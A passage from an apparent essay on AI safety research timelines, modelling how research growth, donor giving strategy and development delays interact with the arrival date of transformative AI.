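Growth rates can depend on the date too, and this matters even without a surge. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 21 or 50 per cent a year, and arrival is equally likely in two years or ten:

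| How growth and arrival are related | Average probability of finishing |
|---|---|
| Independent | 26% |
| Fast growth always comes with early arrival | 21% |
| Fast growth always comes with late arrival | 32% |

Fast growth in research effort raises the probability of finishing mainly when there are ten years left, and hardly at all when there are two. If the events that speed up hiring also make transformative AI arrive sooner, the fast growth will happen when there is the least time to benefit from it.

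There is good reason to expect that pattern, because much of future donors' wealth is in AI companies. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* uses this point in an argument about when to give. The philosopher Will MacAskill had proposed that large donors invest now and give most of their money during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, which would in effect be a late surge. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson suggest that investments could grow 10- to 100-fold and that AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring.

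Manifund replied that other donors' AI shares would grow just as much. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion now and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the money grew to $10 billion and provide 1 per cent of a $1 trillion annual total. The $1 trillion figure is invented, but the argument holds if each doubling of total work is worth the same. MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5 per cent of their budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund thought 30 to 50 per cent would be better. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning step by step from real-world experience, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

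The link can also work in the other direction, with the date depending on safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose all the value of the company's services for two years, and 13 per cent over five. This plan costs far more than the one that held the date fixed, so the two aren't equivalent, but it suggests how much a projection can miss by assuming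 that research can't move the deadline.

The effort required may also depend on the date. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that early arrival of transformative AI is riskier but also easier to prepare for, because less will have changed by then. If it is riskier because alignment would need more work, the two-year probabilities are too high. But if today's methods would apply almost unchanged to the systems of 2028, the same number of researcher-years may bring the field closer to finishing by 2028 than by 2036.
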